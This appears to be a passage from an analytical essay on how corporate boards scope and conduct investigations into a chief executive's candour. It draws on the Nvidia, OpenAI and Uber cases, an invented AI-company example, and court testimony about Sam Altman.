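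Several academics sharply criticized the reinstatement in interviews with Huamani and Chan. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins called it "crazy" to give in to pressure and rehire someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought Huang had learned he could do anything he wanted. Daniel Kinderman of the University of Delaware said a board isn't independent if a president tells directors what to do. None of them had seen the board's evidence, but their concern about pressure is fair, because the directors went from unanimously backing Huang's resignation to unanimously reinstating him in twelve days without publishing any new facts about his conduct.

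The effect on the investigation got less attention. Kress and the compliance teams are likely witnesses, and they all work under Huang again. Wachtell can still interview them, and Huang has promised to cooperate, but they now know that the board wants him in the job.

On balance, the board had respectable reasons to want Huang back, but much weaker reasons to vouch for his candour at that point, and it did not need to. It could have brought him back provisionally and said that his position depended on the committee's report. The announcement says the investigation will continue but attaches no such condition.

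By early December Nvidia had announced no findings. On 3 December Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify about Huang's relationships, his departure and his return. California's attorney general is asking whether Nvidia misled investors and whether chips or confidential information went to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was opening a civil investigation into the company's disclosures. Nvidia says it is cooperating with government inquiries. If any of these investigators obtains documents that the committee missed, the board will have to explain why it was satisfied so early.

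### OpenAI also rehired first

At OpenAI, too, the decision to rehire came before the review. Nvidia did better in one respect, because its directors chose their lawyers before Huang's return was discussed.

OpenAI was also more careful than Nvidia. Taylor and Summers had not voted to rehire Altman, whereas Nvidia's committee members are in effect reviewing their own decision.

OpenAI also kept Altman off the board until WilmerHale had finished its review, so the directors could have acted on a critical report by leaving him off the board without dismissing him. Nvidia gave Huang back his job and his board seat on the same day. If its committee finds that he withheld something important, the directors will have to reverse that decision or explain why they are letting it stand.

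## Setting the scope: which questions the reviewer may ask

Even a committee with no ties to the executive will learn little if it gives its lawyers the wrong questions. Those questions make up the review's scope, which is usually set out in the board resolution that creates the committee and the letter that engages the law firm. OpenAI has published neither document, so outsiders have to infer the scope of its review from a few sentences in its announcements.

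### The parts of a scope

A committee must decide whether to investigate an event or a pattern. An event is easier to investigate because it has a date and a known list of participants. But directors who distrust a chief executive often worry about a pattern. A person familiar with the talks over Altman's return described the directors' slow loss of trust in him without pointing to any serious wrongdoing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). Lawyers who examine the incidents in a pattern one at a time may find an innocent explanation for each and never ask whether the explanations are believable together.

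The period the review covers matters for the same reason. If that period starts a week before the crisis, the lawyers will see how the directors and the executive fell out but miss the years in which the distrust built up.

The committee also chooses whose conduct to examine. It can include the directors who made the accusation. This is fair to the executive, because those directors may have acted rashly or for reasons of their own, but it also gives the lawyers someone other than the executive to criticise.

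The standard is the test that the conduct has to meet. An executive can break the company's code of conduct or mislead the directors without breaking the law, so lawyers who ask only about crimes can truthfully report finding none even when there was other misconduct.

Investigators nearly always come across something they weren't looking for. If their instructions let them follow new leads, they can look into it without asking permission. Otherwise they have to ask the committee, which can refuse without anyone outside hearing of it.

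Finally, the committee decides whether to ask for findings of fact, recommendations or both. If it asks only for recommendations, it may receive a long list of reforms and no account of what went wrong.

| Part of the scope | Who can change it | How a narrow choice shows in what the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Event or pattern | The committee, or the full board if its resolution fixed the subject | Findings about one decision and none about habits |
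| Period | The committee, often because the lawyers ask | No start date, or one close to the crisis |
| People | The committee, or the full board if a committee member comes under suspicion | Conclusions about only one side of a dispute |
| Standard | The committee, though it cannot alter the law or the executive's contract | Assurances about legality and nothing about honesty |
| New leads | The lawyers, if their instructions allow it; otherwise the committee | Answers to the original accusation only |
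| Form of the result | The committee, as the lawyers' client | Recommendations without facts, or conclusions without reasons |

The executive under investigation should have no say in setting the scope. Former directors have no formal say, even if they made the accusation. OpenAI's departing directors obtained a promise of an investigation as part of the deal that brought Altman back, but after leaving the board they could not insist on its terms.

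An investigation's scope can be narrow for legitimate reasons. An executive who faces a specific accusation knows what he has to answer. Lawyers who are free to look into anything will take much longer, and they will probably find something embarrassing about anyone who has run a company for years. After the staff revolt, OpenAI's new directors could reasonably want an answer within months.

### How OpenAI worded its scope

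The description of OpenAI's review changed before anyone saw a result. On 20 November 2023, Shear wanted his investigator to look into "the entire process leading up to this point", which The Hill (2023) took to mean the process that led to Altman's removal. Two days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's source said the investigation would cover Altman himself as well as the events. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) also reported that the departing directors had secured a commitment to investigate both Altman's conduct and the events leading up to his removal.

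OpenAI itself described the subject of the review differently. Taylor promised staff "a review of the recent events", and Altman welcomed a review of "all recent events". By March 2024, OpenAI was describing the subject as "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal" of Altman and Brockman from the board, and Altman's dismissal as chief executive.

Axios described Altman's conduct as half of the review's subject, but OpenAI's descriptions leave it out. The difference may mean little, because Axios was paraphrasing an unpublished agreement, and the events concerning a dismissal naturally include the reasons for it. But the word "events" suits a chief executive better than "conduct", because it also covers what the directors did to him. WilmerHale did later fault the old directors for acting in haste.

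The summary does not support the complaint, made by sceptics when it appeared, that the lawyers had looked only at the firing. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale had also evaluated "management and governance issues that had been brought to the prior Board's attention", together with additional issues that the firm identified itself. OpenAI put no start date on these issues and did not limit them to the removal, so on paper the lawyers could go back years and follow new leads.

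The old board complained that Altman had not been candid with it, so the most important evidence might be something the directors were never told. Such a matter could not be among the issues "brought to the prior Board's attention", so WilmerHale would have had to discover it. OpenAI has not said which additional issues the firm identified, how many there were or what it concluded about them. The company also said that the lawyers "evaluated various corporate actions", but did not name any.

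The summary is only a few hundred words long, and an omission from it does not prove that the lawyers ignored a subject. But readers cannot tell from it whether WilmerHale examined:

- how many years of Altman's dealings with the board, or which of his statements to directors;
- whether any particular statement was true;
- whether he lied to other directors in an attempt to push Toner off the board, as she alleged on the TED AI podcast in May 2024;
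- whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures;
- his outside business interests, although the board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy when it announced the result;
- Brockman's own conduct, although the old board had removed him too and the new one declared its full confidence in him;
- the terms on which employees left the company.

The last of these became a public controversy two months after the review ended. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had given up his equity so that the company's exit agreement would not bind him. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but that the provision should not have been in its documents. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. If that is right, he could not have told the directors about it. WilmerHale was still free to examine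 governance issues of this kind, but the public does not know whether it examined this one.

After Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the former directors' claims about OpenAI. They wrote that both women had given ample input to the review and that it had thoroughly examined the issues Toner kept raising. Taylor and Summers are in a position to know, but they did not list those issues, so readers cannot check her allegations against what the lawyers covered.

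They also relied on WilmerHale's finding that worries about safety had not prompted the removal. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) described the board as pushing back on the idea that such concerns had made the removal necessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called this an attack on a straw man, since the old board had complained about candour and had never said that an immediate safety issue moved it to act. He is right about the old board's statement. The finding also concerns the directors' motives, so it does not establish that the company's safety work was sound. Lawyers would need to ask different questions of different witnesses to establish that.

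### Uber's two reviews

In 2017 Uber had two law firms working on related complaints, but the scopes of their assignments were quite different. On 19 February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published a blog post about her year at the company. She wrote that a manager had propositioned her and that the human resources department would only warn him because it was his first offence. She later met other women who said they had reported the same man before she joined.

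The next day, Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, both partners at Covington & Burling. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, told employees about Holder's appointment himself, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The board did not create a special committee until 1 March, so the company had chosen the lawyers before there was a committee to instruct them.

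A second firm, Perkins Coie, handled the individual complaints. The Los Angeles Times described it as assisting Covington, while DW's *Uber boss Kalanick steps down for a while* described two separate examinations. Both fit The Virginia Gazette's (2017) report that Holder's team came across specific cases of alleged misconduct and passed them to Perkins Coie to investigate and resolve.

Perkins Coie reviewed 215 complaints, some dating from 2012, three years before Fowler joined. On 6 June it told staff the results. Some outlets reported 20 dismissals, but *Uber Said to Have Fired More Than 20 Employees After Internal Investigation* (Marinova, 2017) cited a Bloomberg report of more than 20. Exactly 20 fits the other figures better. *Uber Fires 20 Employees After Harassment Probe* (General Counsel News) reported that Uber took action in 58 cases. *Uber Fires 20 After Sexual Harassment Investigation*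 (PYMNTS) reported that 31 employees were sent to counselling or training and seven received written warnings, which leaves 20. Another 100 complaints led to no action and 57 were still open, which accounts for all 215.

Only 47 of the complaints concerned sexual harassment, though headlines about the dismissals usually mentioned it. Another 54 concerned discrimination, 45 unprofessional behaviour, 33 bullying and 36 other matters.

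With this scope, Perkins Coie could decide whether a particular employee had done what a colleague said, and what should happen to them. It could not tell from case files alone why so many complaints had piled up, or whether senior managers had tolerated the behaviour. The public learned even less, because Uber released no names or details. The totals also do not show how many of the 100 complaints that led to no action were unfounded and how many the lawyers could not prove.

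Covington had the broader questions. The special committee asked it to evaluate Uber's workplace in relation to Fowler's allegations, whether the company's policies were good enough to prevent and deal with such behaviour, and how Uber could make its commitment to diversity real for employees. Covington & Burling (2017) reported more than 200 interviews, anonymous online focus groups and searches of databases holding over three million documents. (WilmerHale's 30,000 at OpenAI were documents its lawyers had reviewed, so the two figures are not comparable.)

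The firm made 47 recommendations under ten headings, counting each of the three headings without subdivisions as one. The first was that the board consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other managers. The firm also recommended an independent chair, more independent directors, and a way for compliance staff to reach the audit committee without going through the chief executive. Other proposals were much smaller, such as serving the free office dinner earlier so that people with families could eat it and go home. The directors unanimously adopted all the recommendations, and Uber's *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017) linked to the full list on 13 June.

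Uber kept the rest of Covington's report private to protect the people who had complained, according to DW. The published document gives no conclusion on whether Fowler's manager propositioned her or whether human resources misled her about his record. Its recommendations offer only clues to what the lawyers heard. They told Uber to drop company values that were redundant or that people had used to justify poor behaviour, including "Always Be Hustlin'", and to ban relationships between managers and their subordinates. The proposed ban does not establish that any particular manager had such a relationship. The lawyers also told human resources to carry out "employment actions" that the board had delegated to it, but the document does not specify the actions or whom they affected.

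None of the three questions Uber gave Covington was about whether Kalanick had been honest with his directors. The lawyers were able to recommend reducing his power without publishing a finding against him. That may be enough for a board that mainly wants to change how its company works, but it would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, where the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour. Uber was more open than OpenAI in one respect, though, because it published the questions it had given its lawyers.

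### One accusation under three scopes

An invented case makes the effect of scope easier to see. Joan Keller runs an AI developer. In March she tells her directors that the company's safety team has approved a new model for release, but the team has approved only a trial with fifty customers. The directors find out in June and dismiss her the next day, without asking her about it. Suppose that the following is also true, and that the evidence for all of it is in the company's files:

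- The day before the March meeting, the safety team emailed Keller that its approval covered only the trial, and she replied.
- Over two years she told the directors about twelve safety approvals. Three of her statements were wrong, and each made the company look more careful than it was.
- She never told them that the team had refused to approve another model, which the company released anyway.
- The company's release form has a single box for "approved", so product managers tick it for trials and full releases alike.

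The new board could ask its lawyers to examine her dismissal, all her statements to the board over the two years, or the company's safety governance.

| Possible finding | Dismissal | Statements to the board | Safety governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors acted without hearing Keller | Yes | No | No |
| Her statement in March was wrong | Yes, as the reason for the dismissal | Yes | No, only that the model lacked full approval |
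| She knew it was wrong | Only if the lawyers look behind the directors' reasons | Yes | No |
| Three of her twelve statements were wrong, all in the same direction | No | Yes | No |
| She kept quiet about the refused approval | No | Only if the scope covers omissions | No, only that the company released the model |
| The release form confuses trials with full releases | No | Only as a possible excuse for her | Yes |

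A review of the dismissal would examine the directors' conduct as much as Keller's. The reviewer might well conclude that one wrong statement, which the directors never asked her to explain, was weak grounds for removing her. That could be an honest conclusion from the evidence the reviewer was allowed to consider, but the reviewer would not know about the other two statements without permission to pursue leads from the March email.

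A review of safety governance would be even more favorable to Keller. The lawyers would find the faulty form, recommend adding a second box and perhaps propose that the head of safety report directly to the board. Each change would make the company safer, but readers might conclude that a bad form had caused the whole affair, even though someone had emailed Keller the truth.

Only a review of Keller's statements would show that all three errors favoured the company. It would also give her the best chance to clear herself, because the lawyers would have to check what she knew each time, and she may have believed the form on the other two occasions. This scope would cost more, since the lawyers would need to compare twelve statements with the safety team's records. It would also miss a serious matter, the model that the team had refused to approve, because Keller never said anything to the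 board about it.

A committee that wants to know whether it can trust Keller should therefore ask whether she told the directors everything they needed to know about safety approvals over the two years. It should also let the lawyers pursue anything else they find that bears on her honesty. It could give the release form to safety engineers, who would understand it better than a law firm, and have someone else review how the directors handled her dismissal. Neither review needs to delay the answer about Keller.

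## What candour requires of a chief executive

Before lawyers can decide whether Joan Keller was honest with her board, they need to know what honesty required of her. When OpenAI's directors wrote in 2023 that Altman was "not consistently candid", they might have meant that he lied to them, said true things in a misleading way, kept quiet about things they needed to know, or told different people different things. An executive can do one of these without doing the others, and evidence that settles one charge may not help with another.

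### Four failures of candour

Keller makes a false statement if she tells the directors that the safety team has approved a full release when she knows it has approved only a trial. She could also mislead them with a true statement, by saying "the safety team has signed off" while they are discussing the full release, when she is referring to the trial. She is also not candid if she never mentions the model that the team refused to approve. And she contradicts herself if she assures the directors that a release will wait for the safety team while telling the sales staff that it will go ahead next week regardless.

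In each case a reviewer has to consider what the executive knew when she spoke or kept quiet, whether the fact at issue was material, and whether the directors relied on what she said. A fact is material if a reasonable director would think it important to a decision. Directors rely on a statement if they act, or don't act, because of it.

| Failure | Knowledge | Materiality | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
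| False statement | She knew it was untrue; otherwise she made a mistake | The subject mattered to the board's work | Shows the harm, but she lied even if nobody believed her |
| Misleading truth | She knew the missing fact and could see what the directors would conclude without it | The missing fact changes the meaning of what she said | What the directors did next is evidence of how they understood her |
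| Silence | She knew the fact, and knew or should have known that the board did not | Usually the main dispute, since nobody can report everything | What the directors would have asked or done if they had known |
| Contradictory accounts | She had not changed her mind, or learned anything new, between the two conversations | Both accounts concerned the same important question | People acted on versions that could not both be true |

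Someone suing for fraud normally has to prove all three. A board deciding whether to keep its chief executive can act on less, and may not care about reliance.

Misleading truths are the hardest to prove, because the executive can always point to her literal words. Contradictions can be much easier to prove. If Keller's two messages are in the files, the lawyers may not need to work out which one was false. Silence, unlike the others, needs no bad intention. An executive who forgets to mention an important fact still leaves the directors ignorant of it, though a fair reviewer would call that careless rather than dishonest.

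### The legal duty to inform the board

Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, has no single rule listing what a chief executive must tell the board. Lawyers derive the duty from court decisions about company officers and from agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf.

In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), Delaware's Supreme Court expressly affirmed for the first time that officers owe the same kind of fiduciary duties as directors, according to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. These are the duties of loyalty and care that the law places on people who manage the affairs of others. The case arose after First Niles Financial put itself up for sale in 2004. According to Caddell's case brief, the chairman and chief executive, William Stephens, did not keep the rest of the board informed as several would-be buyers made offers and asked to examine the company.

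A commentary from the law firm Allen Matkins objects to the court's wording. Officers are agents of the company and directors are not, so on this view an officer's duties come from agency law. This matters for candour because agency law is more specific about disclosure. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Duties of Agents and Principals*, in the textbook LibreTexts, says agents must disclose all material facts that affect the interests of those they act for.

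Section 8.11 of the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, is worded more carefully. It requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent has reason to think the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The agent may withhold a fact if sharing it would breach a superior duty to someone else. A chief executive is the company's agent, and the board acts for the company, so in practice the duty is owed mainly to the directors. The directors can make the duty stricter by specifying what they want to be told. If they have asked for notice of every product launch, for example, the chief executive can hardly justify leaving one out because it seemed minor.

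The duty is strictest when the executive's own money is involved. John Haley, the chief executive of Towers Watson, negotiated its 2016 merger with Willis Group. His directors knew that he was likely to lead the combined company and earn more. Shareholders who sued alleged that he did not tell the directors that an investor had proposed much higher pay for him during the negotiations. Valihura (2020), in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, revived their claims, which a lower court had dismissed. On the facts alleged, a reasonable director would have wanted to know about the proposal, and a general awareness of his conflict was not enough. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director’s Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020) acknowledged that it can be hard to tell how much a director must disclose, and advised disclosing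 more when in doubt.

Both decisions came early in their lawsuits, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so neither established that the executive had broken his duty. Both also concerned the sale or merger of a company, so they give much less guidance on whether a chief executive must warn the board about a new product.

### Losing trust without a breach of duty

Directors have to decide whether they can believe the next thing the chief executive tells them, whereas a court decides whether someone should be held legally responsible for a past act. Directors hear hundreds of statements from the chief executive in a year and can check very few. They may therefore conclude from a handful of errors that the rest are unsafe to rely on, even if those errors would never support a lawsuit.

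On the weekend after OpenAI's board removed Altman, the company told employees that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, as Fortune (2023) reported. Toner's stated reason for the removal, the board's ability to supervise the company, did not depend on misconduct of that kind, so ruling it out did not mean the directors had no case. McCauley later testified that OpenAI's structure had depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

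David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave a stricter version of this view as an expert witness for Elon Musk. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. He was charging $1,500 an hour and judging facts the lawyer had supplied. But he was right to separate the truth of the statement from the safety of the model, because one does not depend on the other.

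Directors can also lose trust for bad reasons. They may dislike an executive's manner, or blame him for a decision they approved themselves. The law lets them dismiss him anyway, so only disciplined directors, or later reviewers, will distinguish a failure of candour from a personality clash.

### What the witnesses said about Altman

The most detailed public evidence about Altman's candour comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyers used former directors and executives to attack Altman's honesty, but the jury never ruled on whether he was honest.

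#### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner, who had joined the board the year before, has long complained that nobody told her. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a 2024 interview covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). In her video testimony, she said she had seen screenshots there, according to Robertson and Lopatto's live notes (2026). Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both versions could be true, since the employee's question may have sent her to Twitter. A reviewer should still find the employee's message, because it would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

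Others support this allegation of silence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so a reviewer would want an email from the time that records the concern.

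The stronger defence is that the launch may not have seemed material. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, and a chief executive who expected little from it might not have thought to tell the board. Brockman and Sutskever were also directors as well as senior staff, so at least part of the board presumably knew. But OpenAI's outside directors were there to supervise the release of AI systems to the public, and an email to them would have taken a minute. I think they would have wanted to hear about even a modest preview.

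Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that Toner said she was not surprised to be left out, because she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". She came to believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Her reasons for removing him included resistance to oversight and "manipulation of board processes". One failure to tell the board about a launch cannot prove any of that. Proof would require a series of questions that directors asked and he avoided. If they had grown used to hearing little and never objected in writing, he could fairly say he thought they were content.

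#### The safety reviews

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from safety review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported that McCauley told a similar story, in which the model was GPT-4 Turbo and the occasion was a launch in India.

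Other accounts of OpenAI's safety reviews differ in the details. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called the deployment of GPT-4 in India one of the warning signs that led to Altman's removal. Schizer was asked about Microsoft's testing of a version of GPT-4 without the required review. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

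A reviewer would have to establish how many separate incidents these were. The claim about the three enhancements matters most to candour, because Altman allegedly made it to the directors themselves. If he lied to Murati, who worked for him, that counts heavily against his honesty, but it was a failure of candour towards the board only if the directors relied on her, or on the safety review, to learn about risks.

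Murati's testimony also does not establish what Altman knew. If the legal department had not exempted the model, his statement was wrong, but he may have misunderstood a lawyer or repeated someone else's mistake. She was better placed than any juror to judge this, and she did not think he had been telling the truth.

#### Different versions for different people

Murati complained more broadly that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Toner said the directors had worried he was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get what he wanted, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Toner's earlier allegation that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board describes the same behaviour if he told some of them things about her, or about each other's opinions, that he would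 not have said to the people concerned.

A milder explanation is that Altman avoids conflict. TechCrunch reported that Murati and Sutskever had complained to the board about his "conflict-averse management style". A manager who hates arguments may agree with everyone he talks to, so two colleagues can honestly remember different promises. But a board cannot base decisions on such answers, whatever the motive. A wish to avoid conflict would also be a poor excuse if Altman misquoted one director to another.

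Murati testified that she had still wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her criticism of him is more believable because she was not trying to remove him at the time, although she now runs her own AI company. Her support for him also suggests that someone who had seen his behaviour first-hand thought the company could tolerate it, at least in an emergency.

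#### His outside interests

The best example of an alleged half-truth is Altman's statement to a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which did not mention an indirect interest through another company. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he confirmed at the trial that he holds one through Y Combinator, a startup incubator he once ran. Whether he misled the senators depends on the size of the interest, what they had asked and whether he was thinking of it when he answered. A review of his candour with the board, however, would need to establish whether the directors knew about the interest, which his answer to the Senate cannot show.

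Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* named the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. This comes closest to *Haley*, and any failure would have been a failure to disclose. Under cross-examination, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He has some support on at least one deal. Zilis described being uneasy about a proposed bet on "a speculative technology", but the executives had disclosed the investment to the board. Disclosure forms and minutes should show whether he was equally open about the other deals, and whether he told the directors when his stakes grew.

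#### A culture of lying

McCauley made the broadest accusation. She said that because of Altman's lying, "people in the company were copying that behavior", and that the result was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026). She also said his conduct led to crises every few months.

This conclusion covers many events, so it does not fit any of the four failures. To test it, a reviewer would first need to identify particular lies, and then have a reason to think that other people's dishonesty came from his. A company that grows quickly under great pressure may develop a dishonest culture without its staff copying anyone. McCauley was also an outside director, so she learned much of what she knew about the office second-hand, including from Sutskever's long memo of complaints.

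### How Altman answered

Altman rejected the witnesses' assessments and said "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked again whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. He also said he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Most honest people would have to say the same, and the admission does not show whether he was candid with his board.

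Altman was more specific about his removal. He said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). If true, this fully answers an accusation of lying. It is a much weaker answer to an accusation of silence, because an executive can fail to inform his directors without intending to deceive them. The word "misunderstandings" also doesn't cover everything the witnesses described, which included directors hearing nothing about ChatGPT's release.

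Altman also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his removal, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. This is a fair point, since people do not usually invite back someone they do not trust, but the directors were also watching the company fall apart. Sutskever testified that he had backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

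OpenAI's own records could settle many of these disputes:

| Allegation | Kind of failure | What would support it | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch | Silence | A standing request for notice of launches, or forecasts showing that he expected a major release | A message telling the outside directors, or plans that treated it as a minor test |
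| He said that three GPT-4 enhancements had approval | False statement | Committee records showing one approval, and a message telling him so before he spoke | Evidence that someone had told him all three had passed |
| He told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model from review | False statement, to a colleague | Lawyers' messages to him saying that it needed a review | A lawyer's message that he could reasonably have read as an exemption |
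| He gave colleagues opposite accounts | Contradictory accounts | Two messages close together on the same question | New facts, or a change of mind that he told both people about |
| He misquoted directors to each other | False statement or contradictory accounts | Written denials from the directors he quoted | Notes showing that they had said it |
| He resisted oversight | Repeated silence, or misleading answers | Directors' written questions with late, partial or missing replies | Regular, full answers, or no sign that directors had asked |
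| He hid outside interests | Silence | Deals the board approved without knowing about his stake | Dated disclosures and recusals |
| He created a culture of lying | None by itself | Specific lies that staff knew about and imitated | Dishonesty that began elsewhere, or incidents that fall apart on inspection |

### Whether small matters can add up

None of the incidents that Toner and her colleagues described would obviously have justified Altman's removal by itself. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior". In her 2024 interview she said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that after years of this the four directors no longer believed what he told them.

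The reasoning is sound in principle. Suppose a director thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board, then learns of five small incidents, each twice as likely to occur under a misleading executive as under an honest one. One incident raises the chance to only 18 per cent, but five independent incidents raise it to 78 per cent, because each doubles the odds, taking them from 1:9 to 32:9. A director who excuses each incident separately and goes back to one in ten every time will underestimate the chance that the executive is misleading the board.

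The same arithmetic shows how a pattern can mislead. If the five stories are retellings of a single event, the director should stop at 18 per cent. This is a real risk in Altman's case, because Murati and McCauley seem to have described the same statement about the legal department, and McCauley drew partly on Sutskever's memo. And if someone found the five incidents by searching years of messages for them, each is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a determined search would turn up five bad moments in almost any executive's career. Nobody has said how many of Altman's statements to the board were accurate.

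A pattern of evasiveness is also very hard to rebut. One email can clear an executive of a single alleged lie, but if he is accused of years of evasiveness, he may disprove three examples and be told that they were only examples. Toner's remark about innocuous explanations points to a further problem. If the directors counted Altman's explanations as more signs of dishonesty, nothing he said could have helped him. Some of those explanations may have been true, so a reviewer should check each one and remove from the list every incident where it holds up.

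I don't think these objections defeat the argument, but they limit what a board can fairly do with it. A pattern deserves weight when the incidents have dates and separate sources, when the errors tend to favour the executive, and when he carried on after someone had complained to him. Murati's evidence strengthens the case because she had worked with Altman directly and did not want him gone. The former directors' position was weakest on fairness. WilmerHale found that they had acted without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns, and an executive who has not heard the examples cannot show which are wrong.

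Directors who want to replace a chief executive can say that they have lost confidence in him, and they are the best judges of whether that is true. OpenAI's board went further and said publicly that its chief executive had not been candid. That was a claim about his conduct, so employees were entitled to ask which incidents it was based on.

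## Gathering and weighing evidence without power to compel

Anyone who investigates a claim that a chief executive was not candid has to find the incidents behind it and work out which happened. The lawyers a board hires can use the company's authority over its files and staff, but they cannot put anyone under oath or punish a lie.

### Preserving and collecting messages

The lawyers first have to preserve the evidence. The company tells everyone involved to keep what they have, turns off automatic deletion and copies the relevant accounts and laptops. It can search its own email system without asking permission, but it usually needs an employee's consent to copy messages from a private phone, and a former director can refuse to share theirs. A judge can order both to hand over their messages. If someone has destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can also tell jurors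 to presume that the messages were damaging.

Important evidence at OpenAI was nearly lost. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the board's three independent directors, and a similar one about Brockman. He used self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Musk's lawyers obtained the memo about Altman for their lawsuit against OpenAI. On 1 October 2025 they questioned Sutskever about it under oath in a pretrial deposition, and he said that lawyers still had a copy of the Brockman memo too. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked which lawyers, Sutskever's lawyer told her client not to answer. She argued that Musk's side had long known about that memo and had never requested it.

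The magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered Sutskever to produce the "Brockman memo". He wrote that the public had known only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think it was available (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025)). Sutskever objected that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed limits of the request, and offered to let the other side read it under strict conditions. Musk's lawyers asked the court to hold him in contempt. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, and then set one for 5 November (Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*). On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before it dismissed Altman (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in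 US discovery win for Musk* (2025)).

Two judges took a month to decide whether a reluctant witness had to hand over a memo that was an obvious starting point for anyone examining Brockman's own conduct. WilmerHale, which had no power to compel, could only have asked for it. The firm may have had the memo anyway, since the former directors had received it and cooperated with the review, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

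Courts can obtain still more evidence. Hixson had already ordered OpenAI itself to provide documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025), and Musk's court filings quote Brockman's private diary. OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* that the quotation was misleading, and published longer notes from the same day. A reviewer should collect the whole conversation around any striking line, whoever is right about the diary. This applies to screenshots too, because the person who took them chose where to crop.

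### Interviews and the Upjohn warning

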